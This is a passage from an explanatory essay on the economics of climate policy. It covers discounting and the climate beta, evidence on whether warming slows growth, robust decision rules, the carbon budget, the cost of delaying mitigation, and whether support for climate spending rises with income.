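The analysis so far has set the damage at $1 trillion however fast the economy grows. This is unrealistic because in a richer world a flood can destroy more buildings, and each life is given a higher money value. Most integrated assessment models reflect this by treating damage as a percentage of output, so the largest losses come in the futures where people can best afford them.

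Here is how the answer changes when the average damage stays at $1 trillion but falls in different futures:

| Where the damage falls | Damage with 2% growth | Damage with no growth | Value today | Implied discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally in both futures | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $115 billion | 2.2% |
| In proportion to income | $1.76 trillion | $0.24 trillion | $32 billion | 3.5% |
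| Only if there is no growth | none | $2 trillion | $226 billion | 1.5% |

If damage is proportional to income, the result is the same as if we had used average growth, but if damage occurs only in the no-growth future, the result is seven times higher. We therefore need to know both how uncertain growth is and whether climate damage tends to be greater in richer or poorer futures.

The climate beta is the percentage by which the damage from an extra ton of emissions rises when people are 1% richer. Damage grows in proportion to income if beta is one and does not depend on income if beta is zero. If beta is negative, damage is greater when people are poorer.

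*The Climate Beta*, by Dietz, Gollier and Kessler, uses theory and an integrated assessment model to estimate that beta is positive and close to one for damage up to about a hundred years away. Uncertainty about technology tends to make beta positive, because if technology improves faster than expected, people are richer and have more to lose. Uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is to carbon, or the economy to warming, tends to make it negative, because if either is more sensitive than expected, people are poorer and cutting emissions is worth more. In their model, uncertainty about technology has a much larger effect.

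This result seems to favor waiting. People buy fire insurance because it pays out when they have lost their house. According to Dietz and colleagues, mitigation instead brings the largest benefits in futures where people are already rich. They conclude that it has no value as insurance against future poverty, and that this justifies a relatively high discount rate.

A higher beta also raises the expected damage, though, so the higher discount rate does not necessarily make mitigation worth less. If the damage is $1 trillion without growth and rises in proportion to income, it would be $7.2 trillion with 2% growth, for an average of $4.1 trillion. Discounted at 3.5%, that is worth about $130 billion today, more than the $115 billion for damage that stays at $1 trillion in both futures. Dietz and colleagues found the same in their model, where the rise in expected damage outweighs the higher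 discount rate, so a higher beta makes cutting emissions more valuable.

Prest argues that economists often add a risk premium to the discount rate but forget to let uncertain growth raise expected damage. His example is the latest version of Nordhaus's DICE model, in which Barrage and Nordhaus do this. When he makes both adjustments in his equations, uncertainty about growth strengthens the case for cutting emissions unless beta equals η, in which case the two effects cancel.

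The increase can be modest. Newell and colleagues used DICE and their 3% rule to calculate the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. It was $68 a ton when they assumed average growth and $78 when they allowed for uncertain growth, a rise of about 15%, compared with a threefold rise in the example with fixed damage. When they kept a constant 3% discount rate in every future, they got $136, because a few futures with enormous growth and damage dominated the average.

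All of these results depend on models in which people are poor mainly because technology improved less than expected. Some economists have argued for a low or even negative beta. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, gave more weight to the risk of high long-term damage. Their model supports strict early cuts and the Paris agreement's temperature targets.

### Being richer on average

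There is also a moral objection to using average wealth. In *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, Rendall (2019) argues that this treats a fact about a group as if it were true of every member. Schelling had made the same objection about people, since a rich world can contain many poor Bangladeshis, and Rendall extends it to possible futures.

He imagines a patient called Bill, who faces a thousand days of severe pain. Because of a computer error, the health service plans to treat Bill instead of giving ten million healthy young adults a chocolate each that contains a vaccine against a virus. The virus has a one in a hundred chance of mutating, and if it does, it will kill all ten million. He asks whether Bill should report the error.

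Rendall says that Bill should look at each future separately when deciding whether to keep quiet. The average could seem to justify silence, because the ten million are on average much better off than Bill, even allowing for the virus. In ninety-nine futures out of a hundred, speaking up would mean giving up his treatment so that other people could have a chocolate, and nobody could demand that of him. In the remaining one, his silence would let ten million people die. The expected loss from silence is 100,000 lives, and the people who die gain nothing from having been likely to live well.

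Rendall accepts part of the case for waiting. Nordhaus had objected that Stern's reasoning would require people to cut their consumption from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year so that people two centuries later could permanently have $130,000 a year instead of $129,870. Rendall agrees that the present generation may refuse, however many future people would benefit, because those people would be far richer either way. But this reason applies only to futures in which people really are richer.

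The objection works against any calculation that uses average growth, such as the one that gave $32 billion. It is weaker against the certainty-equivalent method, which discounts each future at its own rate before averaging, and Rendall exempts Weitzman's version for this reason. He adds that a positive δ can still make a distant catastrophe count for almost nothing. If δ is 1.5%, $1 trillion of damage five centuries away has a present value of less than $600 million, even in a world without growth.

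A defender of waiting could reasonably reply that if people in some futures are poor because of war or bad government, better schools or more savings might help them more than a cooler climate would. Rendall's argument is strongest where the climate itself makes people poor, which could happen if warming slows economic growth.

### Evidence that warming slows growth

In most models, a hot year destroys some output and then the economy grows as before. But heat may also damage what future growth depends on, such as machinery, health or research. If warming reduces each year's output by 2%, people in 75 years will be 2% poorer than they would have been. If it instead lowers annual growth from 2% to 1.75%, they will be 17% poorer, and the gap will keep widening.

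In a 2015 article in the *Economic Journal*, Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern tested how slower growth caused by warming would affect climate policy. In the standard version of William Nordhaus's DICE model at the time, technology improved at the same rate however hot the planet became. Dietz and Stern changed the model so that warming also reduced capital or productivity, and allowed for steeper damage and a more sensitive climate. With these changes, the model supported deep cuts in emissions.

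The best-known evidence for an effect on growth also dates from 2015, when Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared how countries' economies did in warmer and cooler years. Productivity was highest at an average temperature of about 13 °C, so warming helps cold countries and harms hot ones. They assumed that each year's effect on growth was permanent.

That assumption produces implausible results over long periods. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) extended the estimate to 2300 and found that warming could make countries such as Mongolia and Finland thousands of times richer than they would otherwise have been, so it had to cap the gains at 500%. The losses in hot countries come from the same compounding as these gains, which is a reason to be cautious about both.

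Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow argued in 2024 that warming affects a country's growth for years but not forever. Countries borrow technology from one another, which stops their growth rates from drifting apart permanently. This seems the most plausible account of how a single country responds. It is less reassuring if warming slows growth in the countries that develop the technology.

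Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, reached a far larger estimate of the damage by using global rather than national temperatures. Earlier studies compared a country's hot years with its cooler ones, while Bilal and Känzig looked at what happened to the world economy after years when the whole planet was unusually warm. In the January 2026 version, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* has since published, they estimate that 1 °C of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run. They put the earlier estimates, including those of Burke and Nath, at 1% to 3%.

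Their explanation is that global temperature is much more closely correlated with extreme weather than a single country's temperature is. Comparisons between countries also tend to miss anything that affects all of them at once. But there is only one world economy to observe, and few unusually warm years have passed without an oil shock, a war or a financial crisis. The estimate has also changed. Bilal and Känzig reported a loss of 12% per degree in November 2024, and a change that large within fourteen months suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on choices about method, even if the true effect is bigger than older studies found.

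Another prominent estimate has been retracted. In 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that projected a 19% loss of income within 26 years and a 62% loss of world output by 2100. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they withdrew the study on December 3, 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

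Retraction Watch (2025) reported that critics had found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and that without that country the projection fell to about the level of earlier studies. Christof Schötz, a researcher in Munich and Potsdam, showed that the study had also understated its uncertainty by treating regions with linked economies as independent. The revised analysis puts the 26-year loss at 17%, with a wider range, but Schötz said that it still ignored many of these links. The retraction also mattered outside academia because a network of central banks had just built the original estimate into its climate scenarios.

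Credible estimates of the long-run loss from a degree of warming range from a few percent to more than 20%. Much of the disagreement is about how long the harm lasts and whether to study single countries or the whole world. More years of data will help only slowly with either question.

Even under the high estimates, future people would not be poorer on average than people today, unless growth is weak for other reasons too. A further loss of about 64% would be needed to cancel the 2.8-fold rise in income that the OECD projects by 2100. But the high estimates do imply a lower discount rate, because the Ramsey rule should use growth after climate damage. If warming lowers growth from 1% to 0.5%, the $1 trillion of damage is worth $85 billion today instead of $32 billion. And if warming is a main cause of slow growth, damage and poverty will occur in the same futures, as in the last row of the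 table.

### Choosing a policy when the models disagree

A government cannot wait for economists to settle on a damage estimate. It could average all the models, but it would have to decide how likely each one is to be right. Rennels and colleagues avoided that judgment by choosing the policy that would leave people with the least to regret.

They built 100 models by combining five scenarios for population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of damage, including Burke's. They found the best emissions path for each model, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 models. The regret in each case is how much worse off people are under the tested path than under the best path for that model. The most robust policy is the one whose largest regret is smallest.

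A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. The first two columns give the total cost of mitigation and climate damage:

| | If damage is mild | If damage is severe | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut emissions fast | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Cut emissions slowly | 4 | 60 | 40 |

Cutting emissions fast costs 6 more than necessary if damage turns out to be mild, while cutting slowly costs 40 more than necessary if it is severe. The rule therefore leads to fast cuts, regardless of how likely severe damage is.

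In the full analysis, the most robust policy brings carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050. About 80% of the 100 paths reach zero later, and 30% only after 2100. When Rennels and colleagues instead gave every model equal weight and chose the path with the best average result, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later than under the robust policy. Under the robust policy, peak warming averages 2.2 °C and never exceeds 2.6 °C. Across all combinations of paths and models, the average peak is 2.6 °C and the highest is 5 °C.

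The date is early because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tons too much, more than forty years of emissions at the current rate, causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little. In the worst cases, the ratio is about fifteen to one. The largest regrets nearly all come from models in which warming slows growth. Emitting too much still caused more regret when Rennels and colleagues switched to the higher discounting values that Barrage and Nordhaus use.

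They also tried choosing the path with the lowest average regret, and emissions again reached zero in 2050. They take this as a sign that the result does not depend on focusing on the worst case. But the result is odd. The best possible outcome in each model is a fixed number, so the path with the lowest average regret also has the best average outcome. Yet emissions reach zero much later on the path they designed to have the best average outcome. This is probably because they designed that path freely, while the robust policy had to be one of the 100 candidates. If so, part of the thirty-year gap may come from which candidates were available.

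The regret rule rests on strong assumptions of its own. It treats every model on the list as a future worth guarding against, and it judges each policy only by its worst case. Adding or removing one extreme model can therefore change the answer. Someone who thinks Burke's estimate is probably wrong can leave it out but can't give it less weight.

Economists who want to weigh outcomes by their probability would reject the rule for that reason. In the small example, slow cuts are the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of severe damage below 13%. Rendall would presumably object too, although he also wants energetic action. He thinks we should weight each rival estimate by how probable we think it is, however roughly, and take the average. Suppose optimists see a 1% chance of more than 10 °C of warming and pessimists see 5%. Someone who is 90% confident in the optimists should act on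 a chance of 1.4%.

People who favor waiting can raise two more objections. Rennels and colleagues fix each path at the start, so their analysis doesn't allow mitigation to speed up or slow down as people learn more about the damage. Also, both of their versions of mitigation costs come from the 2016 edition of DICE and differ mainly in when the world can start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. They therefore tested a wide range of assumptions about the damage from warming, but a much narrower range about the cost of cutting emissions quickly.

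## Working out what delay adds to the cost

Postponing mitigation while keeping the same limit on warming means cutting emissions faster later. The required rate is easy to calculate, but the extra cost is harder to work out.

### The carbon budget

Warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A limit on warming therefore implies a carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before reaching that limit.

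Suppose, in round numbers, that emissions are 40 billion tons a year and the remaining budget is 800 billion tons. If emissions start falling now and decline to zero in a straight line, they average 20 billion tons a year, so the decline can take 40 years. If they stay at 40 billion tons for ten years first, half the budget is gone and the decline can take only 20 years. Each year of delay shortens the decline by two years, because a year at the full rate uses as much of the budget as two years of decline. After twenty years of delay, the budget would be used up and emissions would have to stop immediately.

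For the real figures, Forster and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimated the budgets left at the start of 2026 and put current emissions at 42 billion tons a year. The last two columns apply the same straight-line arithmetic to their budgets:

| Limit and chance of staying below it | Budget (billion tons) | Years to reach zero, starting now | Years to reach zero, starting in ten years |
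| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 °C, 50% | 130 | 6 | budget already spent |
| 1.7 °C, 50% | 500 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 °C, 67% | 860 | 41 | 21 |
| 2 °C, 50% | 1,050 | 50 | 30 |

The last column assumes that emissions stay flat during the wait, which is close to the recent trend. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tons this year and gives a slightly larger 1.5 °C budget of 150 billion tons. According to Forster and colleagues, the budgets could be about 200 billion tons higher or lower, depending on how far the world cuts methane and other pollutants.

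### The timing debate of 1996 and 1997

Economists and climate scientists argued about these trade-offs in the 1990s, when targets were usually set as a concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm). Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, designed emissions paths that stay close to business as usual at first and then fall more steeply to meet the same target.

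The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases*, a 1997 technical paper, explained why starting emission cuts late might be cheaper. Power plants and buildings last for decades, so replacing them only when they wear out saves money. Technology also improves over time, and discounting lowers the present value of later costs. The late-start path to 550 ppm also allowed emissions of 990 billion tons of carbon by 2100, compared with 870 billion for the early-start path, because oceans and plants have more time to absorb carbon that is emitted early. This last advantage largely disappears if the target is a temperature, because warming depends on cumulative emissions.

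According to the IPCC paper, even the late-start paths required cleaner new equipment, immediate research, and every measure that already paid for itself, so they did not amount to "wait and see". They also meant more warming along the way. Until about 2050, temperatures were higher on the late-start path to 550 ppm than on an early-start path to 750 ppm.

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, replied that the models behind this advice made it too easy to change course. In their own model, the cost in any year is proportional to

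x² + D²A²

Here x is the share of emissions avoided, A is the increase in that share since the year before, and D is roughly how many years the energy system takes to change. The x² term is the continuing cost of running a cleaner economy, and the D²A² term is the cost of switching to one.

The changeover cost depends on the square of A, so a faster transition costs more. In the round-number example, waiting ten years cuts the transition from 40 years to 20. A doubles, so the changeover cost is four times as high each year for half as many years, and the total doubles. Discounting offsets little of this, because the midpoint of the transition is twenty years away in either case. Even at a 5% discount rate, the present value of the changeover cost rises by more than three-quarters. However, waiting does avoid ten years of the continuing cost.

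Ha-Duong and colleagues calculated how much the total discounted cost would rise if mitigation started in 2020 instead of 1997:

| Ceiling | If D is 20 years | If D is 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 450 ppm | 25% to 32% | 70% to 72% |
| 550 ppm | 2% to 3% | 8% to 10% |

These increases already account for the benefit of paying later, using discount rates of 3% and 5%, so subtracting that benefit from them would count it twice.

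In the early models, delay added little to the cost if the world could accept 550 ppm, but a lot if it needed 450 ppm. A later review by Dumas (2004) describes those models the same way. Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, associate 450 ppm with a limit of 2 °C, so the Paris agreement's limits fall in the case where delay is expensive. The concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere is already about 428 ppm.

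The other disagreement was about D. Most models effectively set it at about 20 years, a typical life for cars and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years was more realistic, because new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to go from 1% to half of their eventual potential. They also assumed that technology would cut costs by only 1% a year. That proved much too pessimistic for solar panels and batteries, so Ha-Duong and colleagues' figures for the cost of waiting until 2020 are probably too high.

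### Equipment that people build while they wait

Waiting for old equipment to wear out avoids the waste of scrapping it early, but it saves money only if people replace the equipment with something clean. Under the carbon budget for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 °C, emissions that start falling in a straight line now would reach zero in 2067. If they start falling in 2036, they have to reach zero in 2057. A coal plant that opens in 2035 and is built to last 40 years would then have to close after 22, unless its owner captured the carbon.

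Roads and housing are harder to replace than power plants because other investments grow up around them. A suburb that people can reach only by car affects emissions long after the first residents have scrapped their cars. The IPCC paper noted that models at the time left out such links.

In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) showed how much early spending depends on the way a model represents emissions cuts. They compared two models with the same carbon budget and the same cost data. In the first, a planner can choose any level of cuts each year regardless of what people built before, as in DICE, the model behind Nordhaus's policy ramp. In the second, cuts come from long-lived clean equipment, which costs more per unit when it is built faster.

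In the DICE-style model, spending $100 billion in the first year cut emissions by as much as 12 billion tons, which no economy could do so quickly. In the other model, spending $300 billion cut them by less than 1 billion tons. Renovating every building in a country takes decades, so the spending has to start well before most of the savings appear. This holds even if the carbon price starts low and technology never improves.

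### Whether clean technology gets cheaper by itself

Adjusted for inflation, solar modules cost about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s and well under $1 today. The price of lithium-ion battery cells fell by about 97% between 1991 and 2018. People who favored waiting for better technology were right that it would become much cheaper, but these prices alone don't show whether it did so because time passed or because people bought it.

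Solar prices have fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of total production. If production doubles every three years, prices fall by about 7% a year, and a chart of them would look the same if the cause were the passage of time. The two explanations differ only when people stop buying, because prices would then stop falling if they depended on production.

A single country that waits ten years while others buy can pay about half as much, and it makes little difference to that country whether purchases or time and research brought prices down. If every country waits, only time and research can lower prices.

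Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied how factors such as silicon and factory size affected the cost of solar modules from 1980 to 2012. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost to policies that enlarged the market. Trancik and other colleagues attributed more than half of the fall in battery costs to research, especially in chemistry and materials, and much of the rest to larger factories. The main early customers for those batteries were makers of phones and laptops, so climate policy contributed little to the early decline.

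François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied American weapons production in the Second World War, when governments ordered goods because they needed them, not because prices had dropped. They found that production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If the same were true of solar panels, prices would fall by about 52% over ten years of continued buying and by about 31% over ten years with no buying. Wartime factories are an imperfect guide to solar panels, but they provide better evidence than a price chart, which can't show whether buying lowered prices or lower prices led to more buying.

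Buying helped make technology cheaper, but such learning doesn't necessarily justify deeper cuts everywhere. The economists Malte Schwoon and Richard Tol found that once a model includes slow-changing equipment, learning by doing adds little to the case for early cuts and may even weaken it. Learning makes early purchases more useful, but it also makes later cuts cheaper, which is a reason to postpone more of them. It is a better argument for buying particular young technologies. An article by Vogt-Schilb and his co-authors on VoxEU, an economics website, gives the example of offshore wind, which may be worth buying while it costs more than solar because the purchases could bring its price down.

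### Waiting for better information

The economist David Friedman's essay *Climate* makes the best argument for delay that does not depend on growth. Nobody knows how much harm a ton of carbon dioxide will do. If researchers will know more in twenty years, a government that acts now risks paying for precautions it did not need. Friedman accepts measures cheap enough to be worthwhile under any plausible estimate. If the harm is at least $5 a ton, for example, people should make every cut that costs less than $5 a ton and adjust the policy as they learn.

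Friedman adds that waiting costs little. In a 2012 article arguing for immediate action, Nordhaus estimated that a fifty-year delay would cost $4.1 trillion. Friedman calculates that this is less than a tenth of a percent of world output a year, but he spreads the cost over 250 years, and the estimate comes from an older version of DICE with a higher discount rate than the current one. Barrage and Nordhaus's figure of $120 trillion is not directly comparable, because it is the cost of staying with current policies rather than of acting after fifty years, but it suggests that Friedman's number is no longer a good guide.

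The argument also holds only if mistakes in either direction are about equally easy to correct. Suppose governments wait ten years to find out whether the limit should be 1.7 °C or 2 °C, each equally likely. They would then have 30 years to bring emissions to zero if the limit is 2 °C, but four if it is 1.7 °C. Now suppose they spend those ten years cutting emissions at the pace that 1.7 °C requires, and then learn that 2 °C would have been enough. They would have spent money too early, but they could take another 59 years to cut the rest.

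Ha-Duong and colleagues tested this in their model. When the ceiling was known to be 550 ppm, the cheapest plan avoided 3% to 7% of emissions in 2020. When the ceiling was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm and would become known in 2020, the cheapest plan avoided 9% to 14%. When it would not become known until 2035, the plan avoided 21% in the one case they ran. The average ceiling was the same throughout, so uncertainty alone justified larger early cuts, and a longer wait to learn the ceiling justified even larger ones.

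Fisher and Le point out that the effects of an unnecessary investment in clean energy last for years or decades, while changes to the climate last for centuries or millennia. Removing carbon dioxide from the air could in principle reverse some of the warming, but Forster and colleagues warn that this works less reliably after a large overshoot. Excluding conventional methods such as planting trees, carbon removal is also tiny in scale, offsetting less than 30 minutes of a year's fossil emissions, according to the Global Carbon Project.

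Friedman's principle is still useful for expensive measures that people could adopt quickly if they proved necessary, but much less useful for things that take forty years to build.

### Estimates for a decade of delay

One way to estimate the cost of a decade's delay is to hold the limit on warming fixed and calculate how much more mitigation would cost. In 2014 the White House Council of Economic Advisers reviewed studies that did this and found an average increase of about 40% per decade. The increase depends on how fast costs rise as emissions cuts get deeper, and on economic growth. *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018) found that a short delay adds proportionally less when growth or interest rates are high. That supports waiting, but *Economics of limiting cumulative CO2 emissions* (2017) found that faster growth also makes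 the total cost much larger. In the same paper, cutting emissions more slowly at first saved at most 0.1% of world output in the near term and made later costs much higher.

*The exorbitant cost of climate procrastination* (Timbeau, Gueret and colleagues, 2019) considers an extreme case in which the European Union carries on until its share of the 2 °C budget runs out, about ten years later, and then pays for machines to capture carbon dioxide. The present value of the cost is more than 50% of the EU's yearly output, or about 1% of output every year until 2100. Stricter assumptions raise it to 200%, and a different way of dividing the budget among countries could change it fourfold. The estimate is an upper bound on the whole cost of eliminating emissions, not the amount that ten years of delay adds to it.

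The other approach is to keep the speed of the transition the same and count the extra warming. In the round-number example, starting a 40-year transition ten years late adds 400 billion tons of emissions, or about 0.18 °C. *AIRCC-Clim* (2021), which describes a simple climate model, found a larger effect. Delaying deep cuts from 2020 to 2030 raised average warming in 2100 from about 1.6 °C to 2 °C and left a one in twenty chance of 3 °C or more. The simulation also changed the paths of methane and nitrous oxide, which may explain part of the difference.

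At the $78 a ton that Newell and colleagues calculated, 400 billion tons would do about $31 trillion of damage. This is only a rough estimate of the cost of delay, because the damage per ton changes over time and starting late would save some mitigation costs. With Bilal and Känzig's estimate of how much warming lowers output, the damage would be far higher.

### Where waiting is still reasonable

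The case for waiting is strongest for equipment that wears out quickly. If people replace refrigerators every fifteen years, they can replace nearly all of them within a 20-year transition without scrapping any early. Letting an efficient gas plant run for most of its planned life is also reasonable if the carbon budget allows, as long as nobody builds another like it. For aviation fuel, cement and some kinds of steel, clean methods are still expensive or unproven at scale, so most of the replacement can wait, but not the research and the first few plants, because later cost reductions depend partly on them.

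Mitigation needs to start earliest in buildings, power grids and transport networks. In *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints*, Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong (1998) modeled a twenty-year delay in mitigation for an economy with a flexible industrial sector and a rigid transport sector. Transport could not change fast enough to catch up, so industry had to make the extra emissions cuts.

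Industry may not be that flexible. In a simulation by Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, industry was expensive to convert and had a lot of emissions to eliminate, so an early cut there at $25 a ton could be a better investment than one in buildings at $15. Industry includes both cement kilns and factories' electric motors, but people can replace the motors much sooner than the kilns, so a government deciding what can wait needs to look at individual kinds of equipment.

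## Checking whether support for climate spending rises and falls with income

No matter how cheap mitigation becomes, the people left to do it must be willing to pay for it. Defenders of waiting expect that they will be, because people seem to buy more environmental quality as they get richer. Dupoux and Martinet (2022) call a good normal if people will pay more for it as their income rises, and a luxury if the amount they will pay rises faster than their income. People twice as rich would pay more than twice as much for a luxury, but perhaps only a little more for an ordinary normal good.

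### What richer people would pay

The income elasticity of willingness to pay is the percentage increase in what a person would pay for something when their income rises by 1%. A luxury has an elasticity above one.

Clean seawater has no market price, so researchers mostly use surveys to ask people what they would pay for it. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, combined 396 such studies and found an income elasticity of about 0.6 for nature's benefits, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 0.7. It ranged from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to 0.9 for nature's spiritual and religious value, so none of these benefits was a luxury, which would require an elasticity above 1.

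The elasticity also seems to depend on income. *Is the Income Elasticity of the Willingness to Pay for Pollution Control* (Barbier, Czajkowski and Hanley, 2016) uses a survey from nine countries around the Baltic Sea, where nutrient pollution feeds algae and clouds the water. Household incomes ranged from under €500 to over €5,000 a month. The elasticity was 0.1 to 0.2 for people with low incomes and 0.6 to 0.7 for those with the highest.

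Suppose a household earns $50,000 and would pay $500 a year for some environmental improvement. If its descendants are 2.8 times as rich, as in the OECD's projection for 2100, they earn $140,000. Here is what they would pay:

| Elasticity | Yearly payment | Share of income (1% today) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | $580 | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | $930 | 0.7% |
| 1 | $1,400 | 1% |

At an elasticity of 0.6, the descendants would be willing to pay nearly twice as many dollars but a smaller share of their income. That would still be enough if mitigation became cheap. If the household's bill for reaching net zero fell from 11% of its income to 2.7%, as in Barrage and Nordhaus's model, it would drop from $5,500 to about $3,800. The argument for waiting can therefore still hold with an elasticity below one, although part of that fall in cost depends on people buying clean technology in the meantime.

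The surveys are a rough guide to attitudes in 2100. Most of them ask about a particular forest or sea that respondents might visit, rather than the climate, and respondents never have to pay the amounts they say they would. The surveys also compare richer and poorer people alive at the same time, who may differ in education or politics as well as income.

The same elasticity counts against waiting where the harm is to nature itself. Drupp and colleagues use it to calculate how fast nature gains value relative to ordinary goods, the effect that Tarsney described:

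yearly rise in relative value = ξ × (growth of market goods − growth of ecosystem services)

Here ξ is the income elasticity, and ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature. Drupp and colleagues estimate that the relative value of these services rises by about 1.7% a year, which multiplies it by more than five over a century. At Nordhaus's old discount rate of 5.5%, this is equivalent to discounting damage to nature at 3.8%.

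### Pollution that rises and then falls

If people will pay more for a clean environment as they get richer, pollution might rise while a country industrializes and fall once it is rich. This pattern is called the environmental Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed in 1955 that inequality follows a similar path. In 1991, during the negotiations over the North American Free Trade Agreement, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found early evidence of the curve for sulfur dioxide and airborne particles. According to *A Hamiltonian Higher-Order Elasticity Framework for Dynamic Diagnostics(2HOED)* (2025), this and later work encouraged the hope that growth would improve the environment without aggressive policy.

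Researchers usually test for the curve by fitting an equation of this kind:

log(pollution) = constant + β₁ log(income) + β₂ (log(income))²

If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, pollution rises with income at first and then falls. It peaks where log(income) equals −β₁/(2β₂). With invented values of 4 and −0.2, the peak comes at an income of about $22,000. Changing β₂ to −0.18 raises the peak income to about $67,000, so a small error in estimating β₂ can make a country that is decades from its peak appear to be past it, or the reverse.

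The evidence for the curve is weaker for carbon dioxide than for sulfur and particles. *Inference on panel data models with a generalized factor structure* (2025), which studies the European Union's carbon market, describes a long literature on the curve that has not reached a consensus. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) did not find the curve in any of its regressions of emissions on income that also included a measure of how sophisticated a country's software industry is. *The Effects of Trade Openness on CO2 Emission in Vietnam* (2025) did find that Vietnam's carbon emissions fit the curve, but in a single country whose income has risen almost every year, it is hard to separate the effect of income from everything else that has changed. The same paper found signs that polluting industries move to countries with weak rules. If so, part of the apparent improvement in rich countries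 comes from pollution moving elsewhere.

There are good reasons for the difference. A city that cuts its soot gets cleaner air within days, and the people who pay for the cut breathe that air. Filters and cleaner fuel can eliminate much of the soot while the power plants keep running. Cutting carbon dioxide mostly benefits people in other countries and later decades, and deep cuts require replacing the energy system.

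Many rich countries have nevertheless reduced their carbon emissions since the mid-2000s. Even if every country eventually did so, the curve would be less reassuring than it is for soot, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere. A country that has halved its emissions from their peak is still adding to the warming.

Higher income doesn't reduce pollution by itself, either. In the model that Barbier and colleagues use, people below a certain income spend nothing on pollution control, and pollution grows as fast as consumption. Above that income, pollution falls, but only because people start to pay for controlling it. Controlling carbon dioxide mostly requires governments to act.

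### Climate opinion in the 2008 recession

Recessions allow a quicker test. If prosperity makes people willing to pay for mitigation, hard times should make them less willing.

One theory predicts that this test will find little effect even if the long-run claim is true. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that affluent societies gradually come to value things other than material security. Rudolph and Gomm (2024), in *How does an economic shock affect environmental attitudes, preferences and issue importance?*, point out that these deep-seated values should hardly change in a recession. Recessions are therefore better evidence of when a society is likely to act than of how much it will care in 2100.

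In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who said there was solid evidence of global warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Over the same period, US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10%. In *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (2010), Kahn and Kotchen used three data sources to examine whether unemployment caused the decline.

They began with weekly Google searches in each state from 2004 to early 2010. When a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", by similar amounts. This fits crowding out, in which a more urgent concern displaces another. The drop in searches for "global warming" was larger in states that leaned Democratic, perhaps because Republicans had been less interested to begin with.

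Two national surveys, from October 2008 and the turn of 2010, covered about 3,200 people in all. Each percentage-point rise in state unemployment was associated with a 3.4-point fall in the chance that a respondent thought global warming was happening. Unemployment in the respondents' states rose by 3.6 points between the surveys, which would imply a fall of about 12 points in belief. Respondents in states with rising unemployment also wanted the United States to do less about warming and were less supportive of regulating carbon dioxide.

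Kahn and Kotchen also used eleven monthly polls that asked Californians to name the state's most important issue. Fewer than 2% chose the environment. A rise of about 3 percentage points in a county's unemployment rate cut that share by more than half, while the share choosing the economy rose from 33% to 36%.

The Google result is the most convincing because it compares states within the same month, so anything that affected the whole country, such as Al Gore's Nobel Prize, cancels out. When Kahn and Kotchen made a similar adjustment to the national surveys and the California polls, the effect of unemployment was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that unemployment had risen too evenly across states for the national surveys to detect an effect. That may be right, but the evidence is still stronger for a loss of attention than for a loss of belief. The number of newspaper stories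 they counted about global warming had also been falling since early 2007, before the recession began.

Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal reached a similar conclusion in 2012, using decades of American polls and surveys from European countries. They blamed economic insecurity for the fall in belief and expected belief to recover once the job market did. In 2010, nearly half of Americans told Gallup that news reports exaggerated global warming, up 15 percentage points from 2007. *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?* (Aton, 2020) reports that this share did not return to its earlier level until 2016, by which time American unemployment was back below 5%. The timing fits their prediction, although a lot else changed between 2007 and 2016.

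*The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes* (Benegal, 2017), a later study of American opinion from 2006 to 2014, found that party and ideology were strongly related to climate beliefs. But exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that people were changing the climate. The shift among Democrats suggests that Republican politicians were not the only cause.

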